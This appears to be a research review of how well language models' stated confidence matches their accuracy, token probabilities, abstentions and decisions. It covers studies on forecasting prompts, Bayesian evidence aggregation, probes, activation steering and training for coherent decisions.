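Training can make a model state near-maximum confidence less often. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it on its most common answer to each question, with a confidence based on how many of the ten answers were right. The share of new answers with near-maximum confidence fell from 97.7% to 49.8%, and discrimination rose from 55% to 77% on the same measure.

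However, the model gave almost every new answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%, so it had learned to sort its answers into two groups but not to state accurate probabilities. Its accuracy on trivia also dropped by 7.5 points. Cacioli had not planned this second attempt in advance. In the first, planned attempt, the model was trained only on questions where its most common answer was right, so it had almost no examples of low confidence, and its discrimination got worse.

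None of these experiments tested a frontier model, and some evidence suggests that larger models behave differently. Cacioli cites work by Kumaran and colleagues that found graded confidence in Gemma 3 27B, which is three times the size of the largest model in the trivia test. Frontier models also answer more trivia questions correctly, so a confidence of 95% would more often be justified. A fair test would need questions they often get wrong. Until someone runs one, the 91.7% figure is evidence only about small models given one simple prompt.

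### Fact or hearsay

Jhang tested recent commercial models, but had them judge the probability of everyday statements rather than their confidence in their own answers. Each model read a short description of a scene and judged how likely a statement about it was. In a separate request, the model judged the same statement with one extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but a nearby water-splashing festival makes rain less likely.

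Jhang introduced the extra sentence either as fact ("Here is something else you learned") or as hearsay ("Someone said that"), and tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The sentence moved the average probability by 16 to 29 points in the expected direction when it was presented as fact. The shift was significantly smaller for hearsay in 13 of the 15 combinations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

| Model | More likely, as fact | More likely, as hearsay | Less likely, as fact | Less likely, as hearsay |
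|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | +23.3 | −24.7 | −16.5 |
| gemini-3.8-flash (high effort) | +27.9 | +24.9 | −28.7 | −23.5 |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | +25.4 | +24.0 | −18.6 | −13.9 |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | +4.7 | −25.6 | −25.7 |

Giving hearsay less weight is reasonable because the speaker could be wrong, so this effect doesn't violate procedure invariance. The right discount depends on how reliable the speaker is, which the prompt doesn't specify. It is harder to justify a discount that depends on whether the hearsay makes the statement more or less likely. The three commercial models discounted hearsay more when it made the statement less likely, while OLMo discounted it only when it made the statement more likely. Jhang noticed this pattern after seeing the results and did not test it statistically.

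Hearsay also made more probabilities move in the wrong direction. The share rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for gpt-6.1-sol and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo. Jhang concludes that hearsay changes the direction of the models' updates as well as their size. But if answers vary randomly between requests, a smaller average update in the right direction would be enough to make more probabilities move the wrong way.

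### One estimate or five

In the same study, Jhang compared asking for a single probability with asking for five weighted estimates. The single probabilities were often 5% or below, or 95% or above. Such extreme values make updating hard to measure, because a probability already at 100% can't rise.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Average movement, one estimate | Average movement, five estimates |
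|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 points | 10.7 points |
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 points | 6.3 points |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 points | 22.8 points |

Asking for five estimates reduced extreme answers in all 15 cases. Some of the reduction is arithmetic, because a weighted average is extreme only if most of the weight is on extreme estimates.

Averaging can't fully explain OLMo's results, because the share of its answers that moved in the wrong direction rose from about 17% to about 40%. Pulling answers towards the middle would have made them move less, but in the same direction. Many answers that had not moved under the simpler prompt now did, often in the wrong direction. Using only the estimate with the largest weight recovered about two fifths of the lost movement for Qwen3 and none for OLMo.

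The five-estimate format was worth using for gpt-6.1-sol, which gave far fewer extreme answers and moved only 2.5 points less in response to new information. In the two small models, the format removed the extreme answers but also much of the response to new information.

### Prompts for forecasting

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether better wording makes forecasts more accurate. Four models from 2024 answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events that their training data could not include, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea by the end of 2024. A control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%, and 37 other prompts added to or modified it.

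| Change to the prompt | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Think of how often the event happens in similar cases | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical base rate | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Offer a tip | +0.006 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

Only the two harmful effects at the bottom of the table were statistically significant in the main analysis. A simpler analysis also found small but significant benefits from thinking about similar cases, from base rates, and from a prompt to step back from the question. The models didn't have much accuracy to lose, since their average Brier scores were between 0.208 and 0.227 and always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25.

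The prompt to use Bayesian reasoning made forecasts bolder but did not improve them. Its forecasts were on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control prompt. The warning about overconfidence had almost no effect on boldness, and its forecasts averaged 13.7 points from 50%.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the more promising prompts, tried prompts generated by AI companies' automatic tools, and added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt was significantly better than the control, and one, written by superforecasters, was significantly worse. With this prompt, the model had to give odds, then new odds assuming various related statements were true, and finally an overall forecast. Newer models may handle such instructions better.

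Bayesian reasoning did better when ordinary software did the calculation. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, describe a forecasting method that shares its name with the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel but has no connection with it. The method first sets a starting probability, using historical data if possible and otherwise asking a model that hasn't seen the evidence. The model then reads each piece of evidence in a separate request and reports how strongly it supports each outcome. A fixed table turns these labels into likelihoods, and Bayes' theorem combines them:

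P(outcome | evidence) ∝ P(outcome) × P(e₁ | outcome) × P(e₂ | outcome) × …

Suppose a forecast for an event starts at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. Three reports then arrive, which are 2, 3 and 0.5 times as likely to appear if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by these numbers gives 9 to 7, or 56%. Without the second report the forecast would be 30%, which shows how much that report mattered. When a model reads all the reports at once and gives a single number, its explanation doesn't show how much each one mattered.

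In a detailed comparison, both methods used the same evidence.

| Method | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same, with the starting probability, averaged over two runs | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Separate likelihoods | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| Separate likelihoods without an informed starting probability | 0.281 | 0.213 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The method did better than a single prompt even when both had the same starting probability and used a similar amount of computing. Without that starting probability, the method did worse than the ordinary prompt. It also has to group reports that repeat the same source, or it will count one piece of evidence several times.

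The improvement was less consistent across models, and the Brier score got slightly worse for two of the five. The tests included questions about facts to look up as well as future events. The models supplied mostly labels, which the researchers converted into numbers, so good forecasts don't prove that models can state accurate likelihoods. Halving or doubling the strength of the labels changed the results only slightly, which suggests that the exact conversion didn't matter much.

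### Ranges from a model

Models can also be asked for ranges, which can be too narrow, as people's are. In *Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed changes to small machine-learning experiments and gave 80% ranges for their effects. Only 33 of the 59 outcomes (56%) fell inside the ranges, compared with the roughly 47 expected from good calibration. All 59 ranges came from one model and one kind of task, so they don't establish how models do in general.

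Wider ranges did not necessarily contain the outcome more often. In another part of the study, the model forecast the results of experiments on 24 datasets. When the prompt included a card for an explanation of the planned change, the ranges were 21% wider on average but contained the outcome 49.3% of the time, compared with 51.4% without the card. More than half of the cards were empty, so the content of the explanations can't fully account for the extra width. Average width can also rise because a few ranges become much wider while the rest stay the same, so a higher average doesn't mean that most ranges cover more outcomes.

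### Coherence checks

Researchers can also check a model's stated probabilities against the rules of probability. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%. The probability of "A and B" can't be higher than the probability of either A or B alone, and it can't be lower than the sum of those two probabilities minus 100%. If a model says there is a 70% chance that inflation will fall and a 60% chance that unemployment will fall, it should put the chance of both between 30% and 60%. An answer of 65% would prove that at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

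The negation check is good at detecting a tendency to agree. A model that gives 80% to a claim and 60% to its negation is probably favouring whatever the prompt puts forward. But a model that always says 50% will pass, although its answers are useless. The check also misses the kind of noise in Costello and Watts's model. With an error rate of *d*, the average estimates for a claim and its negation add up to

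[P + d − 2dP] + [(1 − P) + d − 2d(1 − P)] = 1.

Every answer could therefore be too close to 50% without causing a violation on average.

Single answers can violate the conjunction rule because of noise. If "A and B" is almost as likely as A, a small random error can make it rank higher than A. Asking several times helps distinguish noise from a systematic mistake, because random errors should mostly average out and a systematic mistake should remain.

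*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reported violations of probability rules in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Jhang also cites work by Wang and Stengel-Eskin in which models listed several possible answers to a question and gave a confidence for each. These confidences often added up to more than 100%, so if only one answer can be right, at least some of them are too high. Imran and colleagues found that larger models updated their probabilities more coherently. However, they measured token probabilities in models without instruction training, so the result may not apply to the probabilities that chatbots state.

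Jhang's two formats, a single estimate and a weighted average of five estimates, should give the same number apart from noise. For example, someone who thinks 90% and 50% are equally likely to be the right probability should say 70% when asked for one number. But for OLMo, 42% of single estimates were extreme and only 5% of weighted averages were, so the two formats can't both have reported the same credence accurately. Nobody can tell which format came closer, because the statements in the study have no known correct probabilities.

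## Whether a model's stated confidence agrees with its token probabilities and abstentions

When a model's stated probabilities contradict each other, other signals might help researchers decide which to believe. These include the token probability of the model's answer, how often it repeats that answer in separate runs, and whether it abstains when allowed to. The signals can agree in one respect and differ in another, though researchers often treat them as interchangeable. These invented figures give an example.

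| Question | Stated confidence | Token probability | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | 30% |
| 4 | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 30% |

Stated confidence and token probability have the same average but rank the questions in very different orders. The agreement rate is 40 points below stated confidence on every question, but it ranks the questions in the same order. If the model skips any question where its confidence is below 65%, stated confidence and token probability both imply that it will skip 40% of the questions. However, stated confidence implies that it will skip questions 4 and 5, while token probability implies that it will skip questions 1 and 2.

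*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) similarly points out that two sets of confidence figures can be equally well calibrated on average while differing widely on individual answers. One remedy is to measure the gap on each answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) does this by taking the gap between how decisive a model sounds and its internal confidence, then subtracting the average gap from 1. The stated confidences and token probabilities in the table differ by 24 points on average, so they would score 0.76 by the same formula. That score looks respectable even though the two signals mostly disagree about which answers are most likely to be correct, so it is still necessary to compare how they rank the answers.

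### Abstention in four models

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B the same 1,000 factual questions, each with four options. At first the models had to pick an answer. The researchers recorded the answer's token probability, rescaled it to match the model's accuracy on other questions, and separately asked for the model's confidence on a scale of ten ordered classes. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

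GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of only 5.4 percentage points. If it had given the same answers as before, it would have got about 60% of the skipped questions right.

GPT-4o's token probabilities from the first round predicted its abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or how easily the answer could be looked up did. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its rescaled token probability was about 77%.

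Across the four models, the correlation between stated confidence and token probability was about 0.3 to 0.4, so each accounted for at most about 16% of the variation in the other. In all four models, the two together predicted abstention better than either did alone. When a model gave two answers the same token probability, it was less likely to withhold the one it stated more confidence in. However, stated confidence was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

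To test cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues used activation steering, which changes the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token (its activations). They calculated the average difference in activations between questions where Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and questions where it favoured an answer only slightly. Adding this difference while Gemma processed new questions reduced its abstention rate from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%.

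The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the answers. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than any answer. The shift is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because a change in Gemma's tendency to choose the fifth option, abstaining, would have produced the same shift whatever its confidence in its answers.

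In the last phase, the prompt told the models to answer only if they were more than a given percentage confident. GPT-4o abstained more often as this threshold rose, but it abstained too often. When its rescaled token probability was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma mostly didn't follow the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably at a threshold of 100%.

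### Predicting what a model does and whether it is right

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind, who led that study, then asked what stated confidence measures in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026). Models answered questions and stated their confidence before they knew that they could abstain. Later, each model saw its answer again and either committed to showing it to an imaginary user or replied "I don't know".

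For each signal, he calculated the same score as Cacioli for how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, and an equivalent score for how well it separates answers the model committed to from answers it withheld. He subtracted the first score from the second to get what he calls the decision–truth gap. If the gap is positive, the signal is better at predicting whether the model will commit to an answer than whether the answer is right.

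| Type of model | Signal | Combinations of model and question set | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Stated confidence, ten classes | 8 | 13 points |
| Without reasoning | Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 7 | 20 points |
| Without reasoning | Token probability | 8 | 2 points |
| With reasoning | Stated confidence, ten classes | 16 | 16 points |
| With reasoning | Token probability | 7 | −3 points |

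For the models without reasoning (GPT-4o, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3), token probabilities scored between 62% and 80% for correctness, compared with 51% to 68% for stated confidence. The results were similar when Kumaran removed a cautionary clause from the request to commit or abstain.

If stated confidence predicts a model's abstentions better than its correctness, that gap doesn't prove that it measures something other than the chance of being right. Suppose a model states 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for four answers, and withholds any answer below 75%. Its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, so the score for abstention is 100%. If only the answers at 70% and 90% are right, the score for correctness is 75%, because the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The gap is 25 points even if the model was sincerely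 estimating its chance of being right.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. For example, if a model usually states 85% when the token probability is 80%, but states 95% for one such answer, the leftover is 10 points. He argued that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, this leftover would be random error and predict nothing. If stated confidence also included the model's readiness to commit to an answer, the leftover would predict whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct.

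For the models without reasoning, Kumaran removed from the ten-class confidence ratings what token probability could predict. What remained had a median score of 64% for predicting abstention and 49% for predicting correctness, where 50% is chance. When he instead removed from token probability what stated confidence could predict, the remainder scored 63% for abstention and 69% for correctness. He concludes that token probability reflects the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence also reflects a readiness to commit to it.

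The result doesn't fully rule out the simpler account. If the model used the same estimate to state its confidence and to decide whether to commit to an answer, a random error in that estimate would affect both. Suppose the evidence supports 85% confidence in an answer, but the model estimates 95%. It will state 95% and be more willing to commit. The extra 10 points will predict the decision without making the answer more likely to be right, which is the pattern Kumaran found.

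In some combinations, the leftover score for correctness was as low as 40%, whereas random error should give about 50%. In those cases, answers with unexpectedly high stated confidence were more often wrong. Kumaran sees these low scores as further evidence against the simpler account, but a systematically biased estimate of correctness could also produce them. For example, a familiar-sounding answer might seem more likely to be right than it is.

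The gap also appeared in the reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, gpt-oss-120B and the reasoning version of Qwen 3), so the pattern isn't confined to models that answer immediately. For stated confidence, the gap was positive in 15 of 16 combinations. However, token probability is a poor measure of the evidence in these models. Their reasoning has usually settled on an answer before they write it, so the answer's token probability is close to 100% whether or not the reasoning was sound. Stated confidence was better than token probability at identifying right answers in four of the seven combinations where both were available. Removing what token probability predicts therefore removes less of the evidence, and what remains is a weaker sign of a separate readiness to commit.

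### Where a model computes and stores its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while answering and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B. The prompts had a line break between the answer and the request for a confidence rating. A model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later request.

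Those activations nevertheless affected the rating. When the researchers replaced them with activations from a question where Gemma was less confident, its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer stayed the same. Activations from a more confident case raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the change wasn't just due to disruption from the swap.

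The researchers also blocked Gemma from using particular parts of the text. When it had no direct access to the question and answer while producing the rating, about 10% of ratings changed, no more than in a control test. When it had no direct access to the line break, about 21% changed. Blocking the line break from receiving information about the answer changed about 20% of ratings, and this effect occurred at an earlier stage of processing. Gemma probably evaluates the answer, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

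The 21% came from a short prompt. With the longer ten-class prompt, blocking the line break had no effect. The researchers suggest that the information also travelled through the many instruction tokens in between. The line break is therefore probably only one of several routes, even in this model.

The stored evaluation is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, which produce its first token, did not affect the confidence rating.

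Kumaran trained probes at the same position in Gemma 4 31B, before the model was told it could abstain. Probes are simple classifiers that detect patterns in a model's activations. One predicted whether Gemma would later abstain, with a discrimination score of 94%, and another predicted whether its answer was right, with a score of 66%. At the end of the question, the scores were only 68% and 53%, so most of the information about the later decision appeared after Gemma began to answer.

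Some of the difference between 94% and 66% is unavoidable, because a decision to abstain comes from the model itself, while whether an answer is right depends on facts the model may not know. For example, a probe would find no doubt in someone who sincerely believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even though she is wrong.

The correctness and abstention probes each define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the two directions were almost exactly at right angles. Moving the activations towards abstention therefore barely changed the correctness probe's prediction. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar likewise found that the directions for stated confidence and accuracy were nearly at right angles. Their accuracy probe worked even when the prompt never mentioned confidence, so the models had information about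 their accuracy that their stated confidence didn't convey.

Kumaran tested whether Gemma 4's activation pattern for stated confidence could influence its decisions. He took the difference between its activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, and removed the part shared with the equivalent pattern for token probability. He then added the remainder to Gemma's activations while it was deciding whether to commit to an answer. Shifting the activations towards low confidence made Gemma abstain more often, while shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma rarely abstained to begin with.

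This is good evidence that something linked to stated confidence, and separate from token probability, can influence abstention. It doesn't show that stating a number causes the later decision, and Kumaran doesn't claim it does. He didn't repeat this test in Gemma 3, because the two patterns overlapped too much in that model to separate.

### Calibrated averages and a misleading cutoff

Sampling agreement often identifies right answers better than stated confidence does. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the two, along with probes, in five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They set their hypotheses and the criteria for passing them in advance. One hypothesis was that sampling agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst.

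That hypothesis failed. The average calibration errors were 3.6 percentage points for stated confidence, 3.7 for probes and 4.3 for agreement among ten sampled answers, and the differences could have been due to chance. The signals looked less alike on the 842 questions that had all three.

| Signal | Calibration error (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
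|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Resolution measures how much accuracy varies between answers with different levels of confidence. After the researchers calibrated stated confidence, it had the smallest calibration error because it stayed close to 28%, the share of answers that were right. It resembled Anna's constant forecast of a 40% chance of rain. Sampling agreement was less well calibrated but had twice the resolution, which gave it the best Brier score.

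The researchers also predicted that the signals would disagree in distinct ways depending on the question. They called an answer "excessive hedging" if stated confidence was below 50% and sampling agreement was above 50%, and "performative certainty" if the reverse. They counted 90 cases of excessive hedging and 9 of performative certainty, so the models appear ten times as likely to understate their confidence as to overstate it.

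The cutoff created most of that pattern. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, calibrated stated confidence never rose above 50%, so no answer could count as false certainty. All 90 cases of hedging came from two combinations, and all nine cases of false certainty came from one. A cutoff can also count a small disagreement and miss a larger one. An answer with 45% stated confidence and 55% agreement would count as hedging, while one with 5% stated confidence and 45% agreement would count as consistent.

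When Ghosh and colleagues subtracted sampling agreement from stated confidence instead, the average difference was −0.6 percentage points. This rules out a large overall bias, but the signals could still disagree on individual answers. Calibration adjusts a signal so its average roughly matches the share of right answers. If two signals both average about 28%, their average difference will be close to zero even if they rank the questions in opposite orders. The standard deviation of the difference was 11.4 points, so if the differences followed a bell curve, the two signals would be more than 11.4 points apart on about a third of the answers.

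Calibration can inflate correlations too. Across all the questions, uncalibrated stated confidence and the probes had a correlation of 0.09. Calibrating the signals separately for each combination of model and question set raised this to 0.83. Most of the increase came from differences in difficulty. After calibration, both signals are high for a model that does well on easy questions and low for one that does badly on hard questions, even if they disagree within each set.

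Stated confidence was also nearly unrelated to abstention in these small models. They stated a confidence of at least 90% in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, but declined to answer 26.8% of those questions when the penalty for a wrong answer was twice the reward for a right one. The correlation between stated confidence and the choice to answer was −0.07. This differs sharply from Kumaran's results, possibly in part because the stated confidence varied so little.

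Studies measure agreement in different ways. Cacioli counted how many of ten samples from Gemma 3 4B matched the correct answer, and reports that this count separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with a score of 99.9%. Computing the count requires the answer key. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would agree with itself perfectly but have a count of zero. The 99.9% therefore reflects how consistently Gemma was right or wrong, and a user can't rely on it to judge how far to trust agreement when the answer is unknown.

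### Hedging words, abstentions and numeric scores

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compared three ways for Qwen3-4B to express uncertainty about short logic puzzles. In one puzzle, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and the only clue is that it isn't in the white one, so the model should not be certain that the pencil is in the blue box.

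| How the model could express uncertainty | Share of 300 uncertain puzzles where it expressed certainty |
|---|---|
| Hedging words such as "might" | 14% |
| Replying "I don't know" | 27% |
| A score below 5 on a scale from 1 to 5 | 80% |

The numeric question may have been harder to interpret because it asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes-or-no question without first asking for that answer. A model that was sure the question couldn't be settled might reasonably have given a 5. The abstention prompt was clearer because it told the model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't determine the answer.

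The researchers then identified 20 features, or patterns in the model's activations, that pushed it towards words like "might". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 mistakes in the hedging format. It also changed 30 of 82 wrongly certain answers to "I don't know", so hedging and abstention seem to share part of their mechanism. But it had almost no effect on the numeric score, correcting only 1 of 241 mistakes in that format, where the model gave "5" an average probability of 95%.

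### Testing confidence without asking for it

Ackerman (2025) designed the tests in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* to avoid asking models for a confidence rating, because a model's stated confidence may only imitate a person's. The tests build on experiments in which animals can skip difficult trials.

In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible, so a model that can detect its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025 and adjusted for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length.

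Many models were more likely to delegate questions they had previously got wrong, but the adjusted correlations never exceeded 0.3. Delegation correlated more strongly with uncertainty in their earlier token probabilities, at nearly 0.5 for the best model. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to outscore both the model alone and the teammate alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

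Models often relied on misleading clues. Several delegated questions with numeric answers more often, although they were better than average at them. Such clues are a problem for probes too. In Ghosh and colleagues' study, probes could predict early in processing whether a model's sampled answers to a factual question would disagree, but a simple classifier given only the words of the question usually did as well. A model or a probe can therefore seem to detect confidence when it has only recognised a type of question that tends to be hard.

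OpenAI's models were also reluctant to delegate, and some models were reluctant even when the teammate had answered every question correctly. Training may have made them more inclined to answer regardless of how likely they were to be right, so this reluctance doesn't necessarily mean they overestimated their accuracy.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question again, is told that its earlier answer was wrong, and has to choose a different one without seeing what it said before. Ackerman compared this with a version in which the model was told only that its answer had been lost. Many models changed their answer more often when told it was wrong, but the increase was at most about half of what it would have been if they had predicted their earlier answers perfectly. Models that did well at this game did not always do well at delegating,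 so predicting one's own answer may be a separate ability from estimating how likely it is to be right.

### A commitment signal or a poor estimate

This evidence could mean that stated confidence measures how ready a model is to commit to its answer, or that it is an often inaccurate estimate of whether the answer is correct. Better training on right and wrong answers might be enough to fix a poor estimate, but if stated confidence partly measures readiness to commit, training might also need to separate that readiness from the estimate.

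Several results suggest that models fail to use information they have when they state their confidence. In Gemma 3 4B before Cacioli trained it, stated confidence had a discrimination score of 55%, while a measure based on token probabilities scored 70% and the best probe scored 84%. Training can improve the connection between this information and stated confidence. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training reduced Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence from 87% to 40%, close to its accuracy of about 36%. The paper attributes the improvement to a sharper link between the model's activations and its stated confidence, not to a uniform drop in confidence.

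The best evidence for the commitment reading is that token probability shows almost no decision–truth gap. If models' decisions were simply easier to predict than whether their answers are correct, token probability should also have predicted decisions much better than accuracy. The steering experiment provides further support, since the part of the pattern specific to stated confidence can change what Gemma 4 does. But a model that consistently acts on a poor estimate of correctness could produce both results. Kumaran himself accepts that stated confidence contains some information about correctness and still counts as a form of confidence.

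For the models tested, there is strong evidence that stated confidence predicts commitment better than it predicts correctness. There is only suggestive evidence that stated confidence also partly reflects a readiness to commit that is distinct from a mistaken belief about being right.

A better test would tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer before asking for its confidence. Raising the penalty doesn't make an existing answer less likely to be right, so a model that is estimating correctness should state the same confidence and abstain more often. A model reporting its readiness to commit to an answer should state lower confidence. Kumaran's experiments couldn't distinguish these possibilities, because the models always stated their confidence before they learned about the decision.

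## Whether a model's decisions follow the probabilities it states

When a decision has known costs, a stated probability implies a particular choice. Suppose a machine might break down, which would cost its owner 500, and a repair for 100 would certainly prevent it. If the probability of a breakdown is *p*, skipping the repair costs 500*p* on average. An owner who wants the lowest average cost should pay for the repair when

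500p > 100, or p > 100/500 = 20%.

Paying a sure cost G to avoid a possible loss L is generally worthwhile when the probability of the loss, *p*, is greater than G/L. Suppose a model states a 35% chance of a breakdown that would cost 500. The average loss is then 175, so declining a repair that costs less than that is inconsistent with the stated probability. This inconsistency can be detected without knowing whether the machine later breaks down.

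The threshold depends on what "500" means. If it is the full loss, the threshold is 100/500, or 20%, and a model that states 18% shouldn't pay for the repair. If it is how much worse off the owner would be than if she had paid for the repair, the full loss is 600 and the threshold is 100/600, or about 17%, so the same model should pay.

### Training small models to act on their own probabilities

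In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) applied this check to six small models, three versions each of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets, on matters such as whether a student will drop out or a machine will fail. Each model first saw only the evidence, with no mention of costs, and gave the probability of the event. The researchers asked five times and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, the model saw the same evidence with a decision to make, and gave a probability and a choice in one reply.

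The study presented the decision in eight framings without stating the threshold. It used thresholds of 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%, but 20% is easier to follow as an example.

| Framing | What the model would read at a threshold of 20% |
|---|---|
| Prevention | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 500 |
| Insurance | Pay a premium of 100 for cover against a loss of 500 |
| Bet | Stake 100 to win 400 |
| Contract | Buy a contract for 100 that earns a profit of 400 if the event happens |
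| Contingency fee | Take 100 for certain, or 500 only if the event happens |
| Sale of an asset | Accept 100 now, or hold out for 500 that arrives only if the event happens |
| Cost ratio | Missing the event costs four times as much as acting needlessly |
| Reward ratio | Acting correctly earns four times as much as holding back correctly |

This design separates two failures. A model may change its stated probability once costs appear, or it may make a choice that doesn't follow from the probability it states in the same reply.

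Some of the change in the probability is random variation. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a model's answer will differ from its five-answer average by about 9 points even when its belief is stable. When the prompt allowed no reasoning, the untrained models' probabilities moved by 16 to 24 points even after adjustment for this noise.

Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions also contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. A model that chose at random would do so half the time. Step-by-step reasoning cut the rate to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, which suggests that many of their contradictions came from calculation errors. The smaller models still contradicted themselves in at least 15% of cases.

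The researchers then trained the models on example replies that paired each model's own average probability with the choice that followed from it. The examples didn't depend on whether the student dropped out, so the training taught consistency rather than accuracy. A model that gave every student a 35% chance could become perfectly consistent.

Training without reasoning reduced contradictions for every model. In five of the six models, error rates on unfamiliar subjects were within three points of those on familiar subjects. Unfamiliar framings were harder. When training left out a whole type of framing, such as both bets and contracts, 16% to 43% of decisions in that type were still contradictory.

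Training with written reasoning brought three models below 2% on familiar framings. But on unfamiliar types of framing, three models did worse than they had before training, when they were prompted to reason step by step. They seem to have learned how to handle particular kinds of payoff more than the general rule.

In another test, Yamin and colleagues withheld one or both costs in half the cases, and in those cases no probability could justify a choice. The untrained models, again without reasoning, correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of all cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always answering "nothing is missing". Training raised their accuracy to between 85% and 99.7%.

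### One belief behind many answers

More capable models seem much more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three settings, which were screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. Some of the decision questions specified a probability threshold, how bad a miss was relative to a false alarm, or the odds of a bet. A threshold of 33%, a miss that is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a bet at 2 to 1 should all lead to the same choice.

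Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. In one version of their model,

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the threshold).

If β is large, the model switches sharply from holding back to acting as its belief rises. If β is close to zero, its belief hardly affects its choices. A nonzero α moves the switch away from the threshold in the instructions.

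For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

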